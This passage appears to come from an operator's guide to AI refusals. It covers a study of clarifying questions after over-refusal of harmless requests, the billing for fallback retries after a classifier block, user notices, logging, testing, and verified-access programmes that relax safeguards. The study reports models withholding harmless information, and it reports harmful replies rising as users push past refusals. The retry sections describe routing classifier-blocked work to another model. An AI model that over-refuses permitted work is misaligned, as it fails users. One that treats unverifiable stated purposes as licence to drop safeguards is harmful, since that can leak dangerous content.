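When the model itself has refused, a short question about the user's purpose can help. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, tested this with 398 requests that look harmful but have a harmless purpose. In one, a user taking a marketing course asks how to impersonate a celebrity on social media because they want to know how parody accounts work.

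The researchers simulated 5,970 conversations, each with two to six replies from the model. A program chose the type of each later user message, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote it. Some messages explained the harmless purpose. Others only complained, rephrased the request, or said something like "I see, okay." Each request had a checklist of about 18 pieces of harmless information the user needed, and the researchers measured what share the model supplied.

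At the first reply, the 14 models supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of that information. Five of them show how much the later results varied:

| Model | First reply | Purpose stated at the start | Conversation with clarification | Conversation without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 25.2% | 52.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 49.9% | 28.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 63.2% | 65.4% | 42.8% |
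| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.6% | 67.6% | 66.3% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 70.7% | 75.2% | 49.6% |

Clarification helped every model, and 13 of the 14 supplied more over the whole conversation than in a single reply to a request that stated the purpose from the start. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that context built up over a conversation works better than explaining everything at once. But a conversation contains several replies, and the score counts an item that appears in any of them, so some improvement would be likely anyway. Extra replies without any clarification added between 5 and 20 percentage points (last column), which gives an idea of how much.

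GPT-OSS-120B was the least useful model at first, but its score rose fivefold when users explained themselves. Someone choosing a model from a single-turn test alone would probably have rejected it.

The gains came with more harmful replies. In conversations with clarification, the share containing at least one reply that the judge model rated harmful rose from 7.9% at the first reply to 12.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 9.4% to 65.0% for Qwen3-Next-80B. Conversations that began with a complete refusal ended up about as harmful, on average, as those that began with a helpful answer. Since one harmful reply is enough to count, the share would again rise somewhat in longer conversations regardless of what the user said, but that can't easily explain such a large difference between models.

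Replies scored 16.4 points above the model's average after users explained their purpose without repeating the request, and 7.1 points below it after users complained or simply reworded the request. The lowest scores followed messages like "I see, okay". The researchers conclude that models treat a user who pauses as suspicious, but a simpler explanation is that such messages leave little to respond to.

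The study supports a modest change in which the product responds to a refusal by asking what the person wants to use the answer for, then includes the reply in the conversation. But the study's users were all harmless by design, and a real product can't check what someone says about their purpose, so an operator should measure harmful answers as well as useful ones before adopting this. The question is also less useful after a classifier block, where Anthropic advises retrying on another model.

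### What one interruption costs

Suppose the zoo's agent is using Claude Fable 5.1 and has 200,000 tokens of veterinary records in its context. It starts a report that would take 6,000 tokens, and a biology classifier stops it after 3,000. Opus 5 then writes the whole report from the beginning.

Anthropic's *Pricing* gives the rates in autumn 2026. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million tokens it reads and $50 per million it writes, and Opus 5 costs half as much. Without caching, the failed attempt costs:

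- 200,000 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $2.00 for reading the context
- 3,000 × $50 / 1,000,000 = $0.15 for the unfinished report

The retry on Opus 5 costs $1.00 for reading the same context and $0.15 for writing 6,000 tokens. The total is $3.30. Fable 5.1 would have charged $2.30 for the complete report, so the interruption adds a dollar. (The models may not divide the text into exactly the same number of tokens.)

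Anthropic charges for an answer that a classifier stops partway, whatever the category. If the classifier blocks the answer before the first word, Anthropic charges only in some categories. Biology is one of them, so the attempt would still have cost $2.00 if it had been blocked then, while a cybersecurity block would have cost nothing.

Most long-running agents use caching, in which the API keeps a processed copy of the context that the model can read on the next turn at a much lower price. Fable 5.1 reads cached text for $0.25 per million tokens, so rereading the records costs $0.05 and the failed attempt only $0.20. But each model has its own cache, so switching to Opus 5 means storing the 200,000 tokens again at $6.25 per million, which costs $1.25.

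Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a refund for this expense. Anthropic charges for the retry as if Opus 5 had been handling the conversation all along, so reading the records costs $0.10.

| | No caching | Caching without the credit | Caching with the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempt | $2.15 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Retry on Opus 5 | $1.15 | $1.40 | $0.25 |
| Total | $3.30 | $1.60 | $0.45 |
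| Same report with no interruption | $2.30 | $0.35 | $0.35 |

The credit saves $1.15 per interruption, or $115 a day for a company with 100 such interruptions a day. It doesn't help in the first column because there is no lost cache to replace. AWS says that on Amazon's Bedrock platform, the refusal carries no credit if the original request read nothing from a cache.

Server-side fallback and Anthropic's library code apply the credit automatically. An operator who writes the retry by hand receives a code with the refusal and must return it within five minutes. The retry can name another model or change the maximum length, but it must repeat the instructions, conversation and tool list exactly. If even one instruction has been tidied up, the API rejects the credit. When the credit is applied, the usage record shows tokens moving from "cache creation" to "cache read".

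The five-minute limit also affects the choice between asking and falling back. If the product asks a keeper whether Opus 5 may finish the report, and the keeper takes more than five minutes to answer, a hand-written retry will cost the extra $1.15. The company may still prefer to ask, but asking about every routine report would be wasteful.

A retry can also repeat paid work. Some tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's side during the request. If the refusal comes after they have finished, the credit works only when the second model continues the unfinished answer. A retry that starts over without the credit runs those tools again, and Anthropic charges for them again. The credit isn't available for Claude Haiku 5.5 or for batches.

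### Tell the user what changed

Anthropic's own apps show a notice when the model changes, but an operator who uses the API has to write their own. A useful notice for the zoo might read: "A safety check stopped the first model during the section on snake venom. Another model wrote the report from the beginning. The antivenom order had already gone through." The keeper then knows which part to check and doesn't order the antivenom twice. People also respond better to a refusal that comes with a reason.

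The notice shouldn't accuse anyone. OpenAI says that an additional safety check doesn't by itself mean the user broke its rules, and that an alert about an agent doesn't prove the agent disobeyed. A notice saying "We detected prohibited activity" would often be false, and a vet who had only opened her own records could fairly complain about it.

Anthropic's API puts a marker in the response when one model takes over from another. For the next hour, the substitute may answer later turns directly, and those responses have no marker because no handover occurred. A product that checks only for the marker will then stop telling users that they are talking to the substitute. The usage record for each response still shows which model answered.

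OpenAI recommends showing a loading symbol while the check delays an answer. Otherwise a customer may think the product has frozen and send the request again.

If an agent works overnight, a refusal notice in the conversation won't reach anybody. The product should send the notice to whoever can finish the work, with the last checkpoint and the time the agent stopped.

### Log refusals and test whole conversations

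The log should record the refusal's category, the model the product requested, the model that answered, and the turn on which the refusal came, as well as whether any output had appeared and which actions the agent had completed. These details can reveal a pattern that a total would hide. For example, thirty biology refusals in a month may all have come soon after the agent opened the same supplier's leaflet.

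Logging the request number and exact time of a refusal, rather than just "request failed", helps an operator who wants to appeal. OpenAI's support team asks for both, along with the model, the exact safety message and a short description of the task. It also asks customers to leave out passwords and confidential data.

Anthropic recommends recording one event for each refusal and another for each answer from a fallback model, then raising an alarm when the two counts differ. This can miss unanswered requests when conversations stay on the fallback model after a refusal. Suppose ten requests are refused and the fallback model answers six of them. If four later turns go directly to the fallback model, the log shows ten refusals and ten fallback answers, so the alarm doesn't go off even though four customers got no answer. Operators can avoid this by counting the direct turns separately or by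 linking each refusal to its own result.

Tests should replay complete conversations, including files and tool results, and repeat each one enough times to catch occasional refusals. The tests are worth rerunning after a change to the agent's instructions or tools, just as they are after the introduction of a new model or new safeguards.

An operator can test recovery without triggering a real classifier. The test program returns an artificial response with the stop reason "refusal" at different points: before any text, halfway through an answer, just after the agent has placed an order, inside a subagent, and after someone presses the retry button. One test should simulate the substitute reaching its rate limit. After each interruption, the operator compares the final report and the list of orders with those from an uninterrupted run. An item missing from the report or a duplicate order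 shows which step failed.

### Verified access for security and life-science work

Falling back to a substitute model works poorly for customers whose main work is what the classifiers are built to detect. A firm that tests its clients' networks for weaknesses, for example, would keep getting the substitute. Both companies have programmes that relax some safeguards for customers they have vetted.

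OpenAI's security programme, Daybreak, has two levels, Blue and Red. An individual applying for Blue needs an eligible paid plan, stricter sign-in settings and a physical security key, and must pass an identity check. Applicants under 18 don't qualify, and OpenAI doesn't offer the programme in every region. Organisations go through a separate review. Approved customers may work only on systems and data they own or have permission to test.

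| Model | With Blue | With Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals, using the Blue setting |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | Not included | Included for organisations |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Not included | Needs further approval |

Even after approval, OpenAI may stop a request that looks high-risk, offensive or too ambiguous, and the model itself may decline. Other usage rules still apply.

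Approval also has no effect on the API until the operator turns it on for the right project. A customer with Red approval who forgets to request it when using Terra gets the ordinary safeguards. The response shows which access level OpenAI applied, so an operator who sees "standard" should correct the setting before complaining about refusals.

Customers can also lose this access suddenly. OpenAI withdraws an individual's approval if the account no longer has a suitable security key. It also removed some people from Blue because of a fault in its own verification process, then apologised and asked them to reapply, without guaranteeing approval. Even an approved security firm therefore needs a plan for refusals.

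Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is for people with a legitimate defensive purpose. In autumn 2026, Anthropic did not offer Opus 5.5 through it, but organisations already using Opus 4.8 in the programme could get Opus 5 with fewer cybersecurity restrictions. For these organisations, Opus 5 could be more useful than the newer Opus 5.5.

Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program that gives organisations doing legitimate research access to the company's most capable models for internal research and development. The virologist whose questions Fable 5 blocked might get access through her institute. The company that sells reports to zoos probably wouldn't qualify, since its product isn't internal research. OpenAI has a special access programme, with its own entry criteria, for beneficial life-science work that needs a less restricted service.
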